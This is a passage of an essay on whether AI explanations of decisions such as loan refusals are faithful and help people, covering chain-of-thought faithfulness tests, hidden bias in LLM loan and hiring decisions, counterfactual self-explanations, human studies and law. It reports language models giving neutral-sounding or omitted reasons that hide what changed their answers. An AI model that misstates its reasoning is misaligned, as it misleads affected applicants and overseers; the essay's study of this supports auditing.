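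The doubt comes from how the model produces the sentence. A language model generates text in small pieces, using billions of weights to calculate each piece from all the text before it. After one calculation produces the word "refuse", later ones take that word as part of their input and produce words that plausibly follow it. The model has learned from many texts in which people give reasons for refusals, so it can write a convincing reason whether or not her debts affected this refusal. People do something similar, as the experiment with the stockings showed. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026), a position paper on self-explanations, describes them as unlikely to reflect genuine introspection and warns that a model may also write what its user seems to want.

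Many models now write out their reasoning before they answer, which researchers call a chain of thought. This reasoning becomes part of the model's input, so it can influence the decision. But the model still has the whole application as input when it gives its answer, and the written reasoning may leave out some of what it used.

Nobody can read the true reasons out of a large model and compare them with the stated ones. Researchers therefore change the input and check whether the answer and the explanation change too.

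### Hints that go unmentioned

Researchers can test a model's explanations by adding something to the prompt that may influence its answer, then checking whether the explanation mentions it. Young (2026) recounts in *Lie to Me* that Miles Turpin and colleagues did this in 2023, using cues such as an answer that an expert supposedly favoured. The cues swayed the models' answers, but the models' explanations did not mention them.

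In 2025, Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether models that reason at length before answering acknowledge the hints they use. They put six kinds of hints in multiple-choice questions. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged it 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39% of the time. When further training made models exploit hints more often, they acknowledged doing so in under 2% of cases.

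Young repeated the test on twelve models with public weights. Each model answered 498 questions without a hint and then with hints that pointed to a wrong answer. The hints included claims that a Stanford professor favoured this answer, that the model itself had chosen it in an earlier conversation, and that it came from unauthorised access to the answer key. The text hints changed the answer 10,276 times. Another language model judged that the reasoning acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of these cases, and the rate for individual models ranged from 39.7% to 89.9%. Models acknowledged the stolen answer key most often (79.4%) and the supposed earlier answer least often (35.5%).

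These percentages depend heavily on the test. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8% here, almost twice its score in Anthropic's study. Young suggests that more explicit hints, a broader definition of acknowledgement and updates to the model may explain the difference. Judging the same responses by a second method raised the overall average from 69.7% to 82.6%. By either method, though, every model sometimes failed to mention a hint that had changed its answer.

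Young also compared the reasoning with the final answer, which is often all the affected person sees. A keyword search found the hint in about 87.5% of the reasoning texts but only 28.6% of the answers. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, the hint appeared in 93% of the reasoning texts and none of the answers. Young calls this suppression, but the prompt called for an answer, not a list of influences, so the omission isn't necessarily concealment. Either way, an auditor should ask for the reasoning text.

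### Factors that move job interviews and loans

In real applications, models' decisions can be affected by influences that nobody planted. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, gave models résumés that differed only in signals of race or gender. With a simple prompt that warned against bias, the models treated the candidates almost equally. When the researchers added realistic details, such as the company's name, a description of its culture and an instruction to accept only the top 10% of candidates, interview rates differed by up to 12 percentage points, favouring Black over white candidates and women over men. In their stated reasoning, the models gave neutral-sounding justifications throughout.

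Karvonen and Marks had to decide in advance which factors to test. Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026), in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, automated that step. One language model reads 30 applications and proposes factors that might matter. For each factor, a program writes two versions of an application, one with the factor and one without, and the model under test decides both. If the factor has no systematic effect, adding it should change a yes to a no about as often as a no to a yes. Arcuschin and colleagues report an unstated bias when one of these changes is clearly more common than the other and the model's reasoning cites the factor in at most 30% of the cases where the decision changed.

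Two versions of a loan application differed only in a sentence about the applicant's religion. Claude Sonnet 4 rejected one, giving the debt-to-income ratio as the reason, and approved the other on the grounds that the applicant's creditworthiness outweighed the same ratio. Neither response cited religion. One pair proves little, since a model can give different answers to the same question, but over 2,500 applications the model approved members of minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often, or about 90 extra approvals. Its reasoning cited religion in 12.4% of the pairs where the two decisions differed.

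Gemma 3 27B approved loan applications 4.4 percentage points more often when they were written in a formal tone, but usually did not cite the tone. Grok 4.1 Fast mentioned demographic factors much more often than the other models, sometimes only to dismiss them as irrelevant. Every gender and race effect the method reported favoured women or minorities, although Arcuschin and colleagues caution that other differences between the versions may have affected the direction of these effects.

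An applicant who got the first of those two loan letters could check the debt ratio and find it correct. The ratio still would not explain her refusal well, because the model accepted the same ratio in an otherwise identical application. This is the same problem as the pretext, except that no clerk has to look for an excuse. As with the pretext, someone with access to the model has to compare cases to remedy it.

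### Supplying the fact that was missing

When a model's stated reason for rejecting an option is that the option's description lacks some fact, a researcher can add the fact and ask again. Rastogi (2026) did this with quiz questions in *Does a model's stated reason for rejecting a candidate do any work?*, where the candidates were possible answers, each with a short profile.

One question asked which of two films had the director who died later. Llama-3.1-8B chose a film called *Nootrukku Nooru* from six options. Asked what it had ruled out, it named *The Hole in the Wall*, because that profile did not mention the director's death. Rastogi then ran four edited versions of the question:

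- A sentence in the profile of *The Hole in the Wall* said that its director had died in 2010. (The sentence came from another film's profile and was untrue of this one, but it supplied what the model had called missing.)
- An irrelevant sentence of similar length, about a season of Chilean football, went into the same profile.
- The sentence about the director's death went into the profile of a third film, which the model had not mentioned.
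- The football sentence went into that third profile.

Only the first edit changed the answer. The model switched to *The Hole in the Wall* and cited the new sentence.

This was a favourable example. In the first part of the experiment, three small models chose among four options. In 25 cases, the missing fact moved the choice to the edited option and the irrelevant sentence did not; the reverse happened in 7. The odds ratio is therefore 25/7, or 3.57 (95% confidence interval 1.54 to 8.26). In the remaining cases, nearly 350 of them, the missing fact and the irrelevant sentence had the same effect on whether the model chose that option.

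The result did not replicate on three other models, all from the Qwen family or derived from it, where the counts were 10 and 6. With so few informative cases, the test could easily have missed a real effect. When the original three models chose among six options, the counts were 32 and 15, a difference that was no longer significant after Rastogi corrected for twelve comparisons.

The strongest result depended on which profile was changed, not on the content of the stated reason. With six options, adding an irrelevant sentence about football changed the choice more often when it went into the profile the model had rejected by name than into one it had not mentioned (36 cases against 9). The rejected option is usually the runner-up, so almost any change to it may alter the choice. Without the football sentence as a control, a researcher could have mistaken some of this effect for proof that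 the stated reason mattered.

The added facts and the irrelevant sentences also differed in fluency. In the third of cases where their fluency was most similar, the odds ratio fell to 2.0, which could be due to chance. Rastogi concludes that it is still unknown whether the stated reason caused the original choice. Scoring the responses was also difficult. An early version of the scoring program recorded the model's choice as the option it had just rejected in 17.1% of the responses that could be checked, and would have produced six significant effects instead of four.

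About 32% of the specific complaints were false, because the profile contained the supposedly missing fact. Comparing the complaint with the profile is enough to show this, without any theory of what happens inside the model. Similarly, an applicant whose bank tells her she sent no payslip can at least prove the bank wrong if the payslip is in her file.

*Accountable AI with Grounded, Faithful, Consistent, Actionable Rationales* (2026) describes a similar test on decisions about whether patients qualify for clinical trials. When a system rejected a patient, a language model rewrote the record so that the stated obstacles no longer applied, and the system decided again. The decision changed in only 26.6% to 65.0% of cases, depending on the system. A clinician who checked a sample of the rewritten records judged roughly 80% of the changes valid. Even if all the invalid rewrites were among the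 cases where the best system did not change its decision, it would have changed its decision in only about 81% of the valid ones. It would still have rejected the other patients after every obstacle it had stated was removed.

### Asking the model what would change its answer

A doctor might ask a model that predicts a high risk of heart disease what would have changed its prediction to low. The model might answer that a blood pressure of 110 would have. This is a counterfactual explanation that the model wrote itself, and anyone who can run the model can check it.

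Mayne, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries*, ran such checks on seven models, using problems small enough to try every possible input. In one problem, the models used only a person's age and education to predict whether they earned more than $50,000, so there were 1,920 possible inputs. The researchers therefore knew exactly where each model's answer changed and could find the smallest edit that would change it.

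When researchers asked language models for any edit that would change the prediction, 97% of the edits on the income data worked, but many changed much more than necessary. Asked how a house would have to differ to be worth over $1.5 million, OpenAI's o3 answered 46% of the time with the largest house in the data, which had four floors, five bedrooms and 10,000 square feet. When the researchers asked for the smallest edit that would work, the success rate on the income data fell to 36%. Across all three datasets, the models found the smallest edit about 15% of the time.

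Random variation doesn't explain the failures. When the income question was reworded in 50 ways for one model, 91.4% of its failed edits failed under every wording. A borrower who relied on such answers might aim for a far higher income than she needed, or earn exactly what the model suggested and be refused again.

Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs*, are more hopeful about large models. They had ten models edit film reviews and pairs of sentences so that the models' own classifications of them would change. The success rate rose by 12 percentage points with each doubling of model size. Mayne, Kearns and colleagues had found no clear link between success and general ability, but their tasks required a precise number. A model can often change its classification of a film review by replacing "terrible" with "great",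 which requires little knowledge of its own workings.

Kalyvas and colleagues also asked the models to identify the key evidence before editing it. The edits then overlapped more with the words human readers had marked as important, but they changed the models' answers less often. A developer who judged explanations by how sensible they looked would have chosen the less faithful ones.

A lender can check these counterfactuals, like any others, by running the model. It should run the model several times, because *From Plausible to Actionable* notes that the same model can give different answers to the same input. *Are self-explanations from Large Language Models faithful?* (2024) found that faithfulness varied with the model and the task, and found no reason to trust free-form explanations that this kind of check cannot test.

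### Explanations that help people predict

All these tests look for failures, and some may stop working. A model that ignores a planted hint has nothing to disclose, so the hint test becomes less informative as models improve. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026) therefore tests whether an explanation helps an observer predict what the model will do next.

The observer, which is another language model, sees a case and the first model's answer. It then predicts the first model's answer to a similar case, once without the explanation and once with it. The score is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation provides:

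gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If an explanation raises accuracy from 70% to 79%, accuracy has risen by 9 of a possible 30 points, a gain of 30%. Mayne, Kang and colleagues tested 18 models on 7,000 pairs of cases on topics such as heart disease, income and moral dilemmas. The cases in each pair came from real datasets and usually differed in one or two details. Every model's explanations improved accuracy on average, with gains from 11% to 37%.

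This is good evidence that self-explanations contain real information about a model's behaviour. It doesn't follow that the information comes from looking inward. The researchers replaced each explanation with one by a model from another family that had given the same answer. Those outside explanations worked almost as well:

| Model family | Gain from its own explanations | Gain from another family's |
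|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% |
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% |

The models' own explanations did better in every model family, which suggests that they draw on some information an outsider lacks. But an outsider with only the case and the answer could provide 88% to 95% of the benefit. On this evidence, most of what a self-explanation conveys is a sensible guess about why someone would give that answer.

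In about 6% to 15% of cases, the explanation led all five observers to the wrong prediction. In one dilemma, a car would kill four men if it stayed on course and four women if it swerved. GPT-5.2 kept the car on course, explaining that one should not actively intervene when the numbers are equal. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, it swerved, even though the numbers were still equal.

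Explanations of income predictions were no more misleading when sex or race changed between the two cases. This could be consistent with the findings on loans and hiring, because Arcuschin and colleagues measured shifts of a few percentage points, which an average over many kinds of change can easily miss. Mayne, Kang and colleagues acknowledge that a good average may not be enough where safety depends on the worst case, and it also does not help a refused borrower if the explanation of her own case is wrong.

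### Reading internal activity

Researchers can also bypass the model's account and examine the numbers it computes along the way, which they call activations. Karvonen and Marks did this for race and gender in four steps:

1. They ran the model on texts that signalled one group or the other and averaged the activations for each group.
2. They took the difference between the two averages as a direction that stands for the attribute.
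3. They calculated the midpoint between the groups along that direction.
4. While the model judged résumés, they moved its activations to the midpoint.

The gaps in interview rates typically fell below 1 percentage point and always fell below 2.5. This is strong evidence that information about race and gender inside the model had affected decisions whose stated reasons were neutral. But the method requires someone to suspect a particular factor first.

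Attempts to map everything inside a model have had mixed results. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques* recounts how researchers identified groups of neurons that seemed to stand for single concepts, but found by 2024 and 2025 that different teams got different maps of the same model. A group thought to represent "God" might instead respond to any awe-inspiring text. In October 2026, however, Nick Cammarata of the company Goodfire argued that most single neurons in large models do have one main function. The blogger thezvi, in *I Can See Everything*, considers this work important but thinks some reactions to it were overblown. Even a complete list of what each neuron does would not explain how thousands of them combined to refuse a particular applicant.

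Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes another approach, which is to train Claude to translate its own activations into readable text. Anthropic also reports finding a kind of mental workspace in Claude, with contents that do not appear in its output. If so, a translation could reveal reasons that the self-explanation omits. But the translation is also generated text, so it needs the same kind of test, in which someone changes the activations it describes and checks whether the decision changes.

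According to Anthropic, techniques that describe a model's inner workings in plain language make it easier to detect unsafe behaviour or dishonest reasoning. A detection tool can be useful even if it is sometimes wrong, because people can investigate what it flags. The explanation in a refusal letter needs to be more reliable, because the applicant may act on it without any further check.

### Letting a solver decide

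The paper on clinical trials avoids the problem by taking the decision away from the language model. Its system, VERDICT, works in four steps:

1. A language model turns the trial's entry criteria into a logical formula and looks up each condition in the patient's record. It marks each value as observed, assumed under a stated policy, or unresolved.
2. A logic solver, a program that determines whether a set of conditions can all hold at once, decides whether the patient qualifies.
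3. A related solver finds the fewest values that would have to change to reverse the decision.
4. A language model puts the result into ordinary language.

Suppose (the case is invented) that a trial requires

stage = IV ∧ kidney function ≥ 60

and that a patient has stage III cancer and no recorded kidney test. The hospital's policy is to assume normal kidney function unless the record suggests otherwise. The solver finds that the patient does not qualify and that the stage alone stands in the way. If the cancer progressed to stage IV, the patient would qualify on the assumption that the kidneys are normal, and a doctor who doubts that assumption can order a test. Within the formula, changing the conditions that the solver names always reverses the decision, because the solver derives both from the same rules.

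This did not reduce accuracy. On 363 pairs of patients and trials, VERDICT with GPT-5-mini had an F1 score of 0.828, compared with 0.776 for the best system that relied on the language model alone. F1 runs from 0 to 1 and penalises both missed and wrongly accepted patients. The systems that relied on the model alone also handled missing information inconsistently. Even with the policy already applied to each condition, they reached the decision it required in only 71% to 81% of cases. A clinician who compared explanations without knowing their source preferred VERDICT's in 13 of 16 cases against one such system and 11 of 16 against another. These samples are small, and the patient records were synthetic.

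The guarantee covers only what happens after the translation. If the language model misreads "no history of seizures" as a history of seizures, the solver will reason correctly from that error to a wrong answer. Misreadings of this general kind accounted for 10 of VERDICT's 59 disagreements with the official judgments, and different treatment of missing information accounted for 31. A reader can trace a misreading to a particular line and correct it. The language model could also distort the solver's result when putting it into words, so the solver's own output should stay on file.

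VERDICT suits clinical trials because they have written entry criteria. A lender could use the same design for a rule capping repayments at 35% of income, but not for a loan officer's impression of an applicant's new job. Like MYCIN, the solver has no information about why a rule exists. It can show that the trial excludes stage III patients, but the trial's designers have to defend that exclusion.

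### A result that would settle the question

A decisive experiment would test models from several independent developers on kinds of decisions that are made in practice. Each time a model refused an application, researchers would record its stated reason and prepare three new versions of the application. The first would remove the stated obstacle. The second would make an irrelevant change of the same length and fluency in the same place. The third would change something the explanation did not mention, such as the applicant's religion or tone. The model would then decide each version several times.

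If removing the stated obstacle reversed nearly all the refusals and the other two changes reversed hardly any, the model's explanations would be faithful enough to put in a refusal letter. If removing it worked no better than the irrelevant change, the stated reason would not explain the decision. Existing results fall between these extremes and differ from model to model, so most likely some models will pass the test for some decisions, and developers will have to repeat it after each update.

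A lender can already test the stated reason for each refusal. Before it sends an applicant a letter saying her debts were too high, it can lower the debts in a copy of her file and run the model again. If the result is still a refusal, the stated reason was wrong or incomplete, and the lender should not send the letter.

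## Whether explanations help the people who receive them

Even if a lender has tested the reason it gives in a letter and the letter is true, it might not help the applicant. Researchers who study whether explanations help usually measure one of three effects. An explanation might help the system's users, such as loan officers or doctors, make better decisions. It might help the applicant find a mistake and get the decision changed. Or it might make her more willing to accept the decision, which suits the lender whether or not the decision was sound but benefits her only if it was.

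### Decisions by the people who use the system

By 2020, many experiments had found that people decide better when an AI gives them advice and explains it. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) noticed that the AI in these experiments was far better than the people, who would have done even better by copying it. In one experiment, people judging whether hotel reviews were fake were right 51% of the time on their own and 75% with the AI's help, while the AI alone was right 87% of the time.

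Bansal and colleagues therefore picked tasks on which people and the AI were about equally good. They recruited 1,626 people online to judge whether reviews of beer or books were positive, or to answer logic questions from the American law-school admission test. Everyone who had help saw the AI's answer and how confident it was. Some also saw an explanation, such as the words LIME had picked out as most influential. On the beer reviews, people alone were right 82% of the time and the AI 84%. People who saw the AI's answer and confidence were right 89% of the time, and those who also saw an explanation, 88%. Explanations did not significantly improve accuracy on any task, even when one of the researchers had written them.

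On the beer reviews and the logic questions, explaining the AI's answer improved people's accuracy when the AI was right and reduced it when the AI was wrong. On the book reviews, however, explanations helped people when the AI was wrong, possibly because its mistakes were easy to see.

Medical training offers less protection than one might hope. In 2023, Sarah Jabbour and colleagues published an experiment in which 457 American hospital clinicians diagnosed patients with acute respiratory failure from written descriptions and chest X-rays. Without AI, they were right 73.0% of the time. They then saw the output of a normal model for some patients and of a deliberately biased one for others, and half of them also saw image-based explanations. Their accuracy changed by these numbers of percentage points:

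| | Without explanation | With explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Normal model | +2.9 | +4.4 |
| Biased model | −11.3 | −9.1 |

The explanations recovered about two of the eleven points of diagnostic accuracy lost to the biased model, and that gain could be chance. Clinicians could have seen that something was wrong because, according to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, the explanations pointed to irrelevant features, such as low bone density in patients over 80.

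Newer and larger reviews reach the same conclusion. Haag (2026), *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance*, combined experiments from 27 articles. People who received advice with explanations did 0.52 standard deviations better than people with no help, but only 0.09 better than people who received the same kind of advice without explanations (95% confidence interval 0.01 to 0.16). If scores follow a bell curve, an average person with explanations would beat about 54% of the people who got advice without them. The advantage from explanations was 0.05, and not statistically significant, in the studies with the lowest risk of bias, and 0.28 in those with the highest. Feature attributions, counterfactuals and examples did not differ significantly in their effects.

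Specialists show much the same pattern. A 2026 review, *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, describes an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons read brain scans. Seeing an AI's prediction raised their accuracy from 82.5% to 87.7%. Adding a saliency map raised it to 88.5%, but the further gain was not significant. Another review, *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine*, reports somewhat more encouraging results. Explanations often raised clinicians' trust in good systems and lowered it in error-prone ones, though they sometimes led clinicians to accept wrong advice. Clinicians often couldn't tell which individual recommendations to trust.

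The most favourable recent result concerns generative AI. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, used AI agents to find and combine experiments from 420 papers. People with AI did better than people alone by 0.53 standard deviations, and the gain was larger where the AI explained itself. But the comparison between AI with and without explanations is across different experiments, and the ones with explanations may also have had easier tasks or stronger models. Vaccaro and colleagues call the analysis exploratory. In the experiments that also tested the AI alone, people working with AI did worse than the better of the person alone and the AI alone.

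An explanation can improve a decision only if it contains information the person lacks. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) reanalyses two earlier experiments on this basis. Explanations helped people spot deceptive text, but when people judged the sentiment of a text, the explanations contained little they could not already see. Someone who has read that a beer is "awful" learns nothing from seeing the word highlighted. The paper suggests testing people without explanations first, then choosing explanations that fill the gaps.

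Explanations might also teach people to make better decisions next time. *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) urges researchers to test this. We can't tell from Haag's figures whether explanations have this effect, because the analysis left out experiments that gave the explanation only after the task.

An organisation that wants accurate decisions may do better to have the person and the AI judge independently and then combine their judgements. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) compares this method with explained AI advice and finds it more accurate in 11 of 16 comparisons. For expert dermatologists, explaining the AI's advice added nothing to accuracy, while combining independent judgements added three percentage points. The method did worse at spotting fake hotel reviews, where people alone were barely better than chance.

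### Finding a mistake and contesting it

There is much less evidence about the people whom the decisions affect. The best experiment comes from Britain's financial regulator, the Financial Conduct Authority, where Belton, Bogiatzis-Gibbons and colleagues (2025), in *Credit where credit is due*, tested 8,860 UK adults. Participants imagined being five credit applicants in turn and accepted or challenged each decision, earning money for correct answers. Two of the decisions were right. The other three were wrongful refusals:

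- The algorithm used a record of a debt-collection account that the applicant had never had.
- It refused someone who earned £180,000 and was using 11% of her available credit, looking only at her debt-collection accounts.
- It refused someone who earned £280,000 without taking that income into account.

Each participant saw one of four explanations. The simplest listed all the data available to the algorithm, without showing what had counted. The table gives the share of people who rightly challenged each refusal, and the share who felt confident that they could challenge a wrong decision:

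| Explanation | False record | One factor decided | Income ignored | Felt confident |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All available data | 92% | 77% | 51% | 72% |
| Factors used and their importance | 94% | 71% | 40% | 78% |
| Factors used, with sources and averages | 95% | 71% | 36% | 76% |
| The same, plus the exact rule | 93% | 59% | 31% | 76% |

People who learned more about the algorithm's logic felt more confident and were worse at noticing that the logic was bad. At least 93% in every group accepted the one correct refusal, so the list of data did not just make people challenge everything. Belton and colleagues suggest that when people see a rule, they check whether the algorithm followed it and stop asking whether it is a good rule.

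This casts doubt on the idea that readable models protect applicants. The algorithm was a small decision tree, and the rule described it accurately. Doctors did find the asthma pattern by reading a model, but they knew a lot about asthma, while most applicants know little about what predicts default. Kolářová and Schmude (2025) argue in *Start Using Justifications When Explaining AI Systems to Decision Subjects* that people need justifications as well as descriptions. A lender that had to say why debt-collection accounts should outweigh a £180,000 income would at least draw attention to the rule's weak point. It is unclear whether applicants would then spot more bad rules, or find the lender's reasons persuasive and spot fewer.

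The experiment cannot show whether explanations are better than none, because every group received one. In the second and third refusals, "wrong" meant that the researchers' model predicted the applicant would pay, and a real lender might disagree. The explanations were also fixed tables, so participants could not change a figure and see the result, as San Francisco's officials could with their timetables. Participants contested decisions by clicking a button and did not have to persuade anyone.

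Almost nothing is known about whether explanations help people win challenges to automated decisions. Belton and colleagues note that little research exists on contesting incorrect decisions. The Nuffield Foundation's *AI and justice* (2026) found no study of the effects on a person whose case was triaged, advised on or decided with AI in the UK justice system. The evaluations it reviewed studied the people operating the tools.

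Seeing their own data can help people find errors in a decision. PPC Land reported that a Dutch man named Jason had waited a long time for social housing without being invited to view a home. When he asked for his data, he discovered that software had excluded him at an early stage because it had miscalculated his income. Like the entry about the amputated feet, this was a factual error, which the person concerned is often best placed to recognise. The false record was also by far the easiest fault to catch in Belton and colleagues' experiment.

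Many people who receive an unexplained adverse decision never complain about it. In a survey of 1,480 Dutch residents for the country's data-protection authority, 19% had experienced an adverse decision that the organisation could not explain. Of these, 44% complained to the organisation and 39% did not complain to anyone. Among those who did not complain, 31% did not know they could and 27% did not know where or how. A line in the letter saying whom to write to might have helped these people more than any explanation of the algorithm.

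### Accepting a bad result in court

In November 2026, two Dublin universities announced an experiment on how explanations affect people who lose in court. According to UCD Smurfit School's press release, *People trust unfavourable AI-assisted court decisions*, 859 UK adults imagined receiving an unfavourable court decision made with AI assistance. One group read how the AI worked, another read how it had reached its recommendation in the case, and the third got no explanation.

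On a seven-point scale, confidence that the process was reliable rose from 2.82 without an explanation to 4.22 with one. Emotional trust rose from 2.72 to 3.60. Intention to appeal fell from 5.26 to 4.46 among people who read how the AI worked, and to 4.33 among those who read how it had reached its recommendation.

These are sizeable changes, but they don't justify the release's headline that people trust such decisions once somebody explains the AI. Confidence ended up barely above 4, the midpoint of the seven-point scale, and emotional trust stayed below it. On average, people in all three groups still leaned towards appealing.

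The researchers think explanations work mainly by making people feel respected. That feeling accounted for 61% to 72% of the link between explanations and trust. Marius Claudy, one of the researchers, says an explanation signals that the court respects people's need to understand the decision. Their account is plausible, but the percentages describe parts of a statistical association, and people who trust a court more for some other reason may also report that it respected them.

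### Respect or sedation

A critic could object that the participants became less inclined to appeal their loss after reading a paragraph about the software, although the experiment did not compare sound decisions with unsound ones. The worry is that an explanation may calm people without giving them anything they can use. The title of *A Procedural Sedative* (2025), an article on the right to an explanation in EU data-protection law, provides a name for this worry.

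One detail of the Dublin results supports the critic. A general account of how the AI works lowered people's intention to appeal by 0.80 points, even though it contains no information about whether the AI was right in their case. An account of the recommendation itself lowered it by 0.93 points, so most of the reduction did not require any information about the person's own case.

Scholars of procedural justice, the study of what makes a process fair apart from its results, reply that people reasonably care about how an institution treats them. Someone who gets no explanation may suspect that a court let a machine decide arbitrarily. If an honest description removes that suspicion, she has a better reason to accept the ruling. People who lose in court also spend money and worry for months over needless appeals. *Procedural Justice and Judicial AI* gives two reasons for letting people contest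 a decision: it corrects errors, and it respects their dignity, whether as rational agents or as members of a community.

This reply is right about what people are owed, but the Dublin experiment did not test whether people received it. Treating someone as a rational agent requires giving her true reasons and leaving her able to act on them. If an institution gives her a soothing story instead, she may mistakenly feel just as respected. Language models make such stories easy to produce, as the neutral-sounding reasons for biased loan decisions showed. A court that measured its explanations only by trust and appeal rates could not tell true reasons from soothing stories, and it would have a reason to prefer whichever wording produced the fewest appeals.

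### Making some of the decisions wrong

To tell respect from sedation, researchers have to vary whether the decision is wrong. Suppose that without an explanation, 60% of people challenge a decision whether it is sound or not. The other figures here are invented too:

| | Challenge a sound decision | Challenge a wrong decision |
|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 60% | 60% |
| An explanation that informs | 35% | 80% |
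| An explanation that only calms | 45% | 45% |

Anyone who tested only sound decisions would find that both explanations reduced challenges, and might even prefer the informative one because it reduced them more. Testing wrong decisions shows which explanation leaves people less able to defend themselves.

Belton and colleagues came close to this design, and part of their result looks like sedation. Adding the exact rule left people's judgement of correct decisions unchanged but cut rightful challenges to the two flawed rules by 12 and 5 percentage points. The study lacked a group that received no explanation and a group that received a friendly but empty text of the same length. If the empty text reduced challenges to wrong decisions as much as a true and specific one did, the critic would have a strong case.

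Such an experiment could compare a group given one explanation with a group given none, with both sound and wrong decisions in each group. About 3,100 people would give it an 80% chance of detecting a ten-point change in the gap between the rates at which people challenge sound and wrong decisions. That is roughly a third of the number Belton and colleagues tested.

How people respond to imagined losses is still a weak guide to how they respond to real ones, and many people with a grievance in the Dutch survey never acted on it. A public agency could run the test on real decisions without deliberately making any of them wrong. It would randomly vary the explanation in its refusal letters, record who appealed, and have independent reviewers recheck a random sample of all refusals, including uncontested ones. The agency could then compare how many wrongly refused people appealed after each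 kind of letter, and correct the mistakes the reviewers found.

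## What the law requires when no reason can be given

Lawmakers and judges have dealt in different ways with organisations that cannot give reasons for their decisions. France bars public agencies from leaving a decision entirely to software they cannot explain. American credit law requires lenders to give their reasons, whatever software they use. European data-protection law requires organisations to explain how the software used a person's data. Newer laws in Britain and some American states put more weight on telling people about the software and giving them a human reviewer.

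### No explanation, no automated decision

In 2018, the French parliament let public agencies make many more decisions about individuals by algorithm alone. A group of senators challenged the law before it took effect. According to the Conseil constitutionnel's *Décision n° 2018-765 DC* (2018), they argued that some algorithms revise their own rules as they learn, so an agency using one would not know which rules it had applied to a citizen and could not publish the rules in advance, as it must with an ordinary regulation.

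The Conseil, which reviews French laws against the constitution, upheld the law because of its safeguards. An agency has to state in its decision that it used an algorithm and, if the citizen asks, describe the algorithm's main features. If a legally protected secret, such as one about public security, prevents the agency from describing how the algorithm works, the agency may not decide by that algorithm alone. An official who handles a citizen's appeal may not rely on the algorithm alone either, and a court can demand details of it. The algorithm also may not use sensitive data, such as health records or information that reveals someone's ethnic origin.

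Finally, the agency must control the algorithm well enough to explain to the citizen, in detail and in a form she can understand, how it handled her case. The Conseil concluded that an algorithm that can revise its own rules without the agency's control and approval cannot be the sole basis of such a decision.

The ruling does not ban all machine learning. An agency can train a model, fix its weights, approve that version and use it, because a model with fixed weights does not revise its own rules. The agency might still break the law if nobody could explain in detail how the model had handled one citizen's file. The Conseil did not specify how much detail is enough or whether a post-hoc explanation would do. Its ruling also does not cover banks and other private companies, or officials who look at a score before they decide.

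The Dutch data-protection authority takes a similar position, which it applies to companies as well as public bodies. In April 2026, it published 31 pages of draft guidance on explaining automated decisions under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main data-protection law. The draft sorts models by how easily people can explain them (PPC Land, 2026). A model that prices houses in Groningen at €100,000 plus €5,000 per square metre is among the easiest. Large decision trees and some neural networks are in the middle, because organisations can make them partly transparent with SHAP, LIME or counterfactuals. The authority cites a study which found that none of these techniques explains a decision completely enough for the person affected to check it, so organisations may have to add further information.

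The authority finds that no technique yet seems to explain opaque models sufficiently. It wants organisations to check, before using such a model for automated decisions, whether they will be able to meet their duty to explain those decisions. PPC Land does not describe this as an outright ban, but a company that accepts the authority's view of the techniques has little choice but to use a simpler model or have a person decide.

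The authority also rejects self-explanations by language models, arguing that a model cannot evaluate its own weights or training. Its example is a model that gives 3 as the square root of 9 and explains that 3 times 3 is 9. This explanation describes the answer, not how the model arrived at it. That hardly matters in arithmetic, where anyone can check the answer, but a borrower who is refused a loan cannot check the decision. The authority's argument does not apply to a lender that tests a self-explanation by running the model again, because the lender is then relying on its own test rather than trusting the explanation.

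The draft is one regulator's interpretation of the law, and a court could interpret the law differently. The authority took comments until 26 May, according to Hogan Lovells' *Dutch DPA draft guidelines on the right to explanation in ADM* (2026). In its notice for a CPDP workshop that month, *The Right to an Explanation in Automated Decision Making*, the authority said it planned to publish the guidance later in the year.

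### American lenders must name their reasons

Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, an American lender that refuses an applicant credit must give her the specific reasons or tell her that she can ask for them. Regulation B, which sets out the details, requires the lender to name the principal reasons. The lender cannot just say that she failed to reach the qualifying score or meet its internal standards. According to the official commentary on the regulation, giving more than four reasons is unlikely to help her.

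The lender must give the actual reasons for a refusal, even if the applicant cannot see what they have to do with repaying a loan. The commentary gives the age of a car as an example. If a scoring system marked an applicant down for having an old car, the lender has to tell her so. The Act forbids discrimination on grounds such as race and sex, but otherwise the lender does not have to justify the reasons in the notice.

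Choosing the principal reasons is harder than it sounds. The commentary accepts two ways of doing it for a scoring system, and any other method that gives substantially similar results. The lender can compare the applicant's points for each factor with the average among people who only just passed, or with the average among all applicants. The points in this example are invented:

| Factor | Her points | Average of those who just passed | Average of all applicants |
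|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 20 | 35 | 30 |
| Length of credit history | 15 | 20 | 35 |
| Existing debts | 25 | 30 | 28 |

Her largest shortfall is in income (15 points) when she is compared with people who just passed, but in credit history (20 points) when she is compared with all applicants. A lender that put only its main reason in the letter could comply by naming either one. American law lets the lender choose the baseline, the same choice that affects SHAP.

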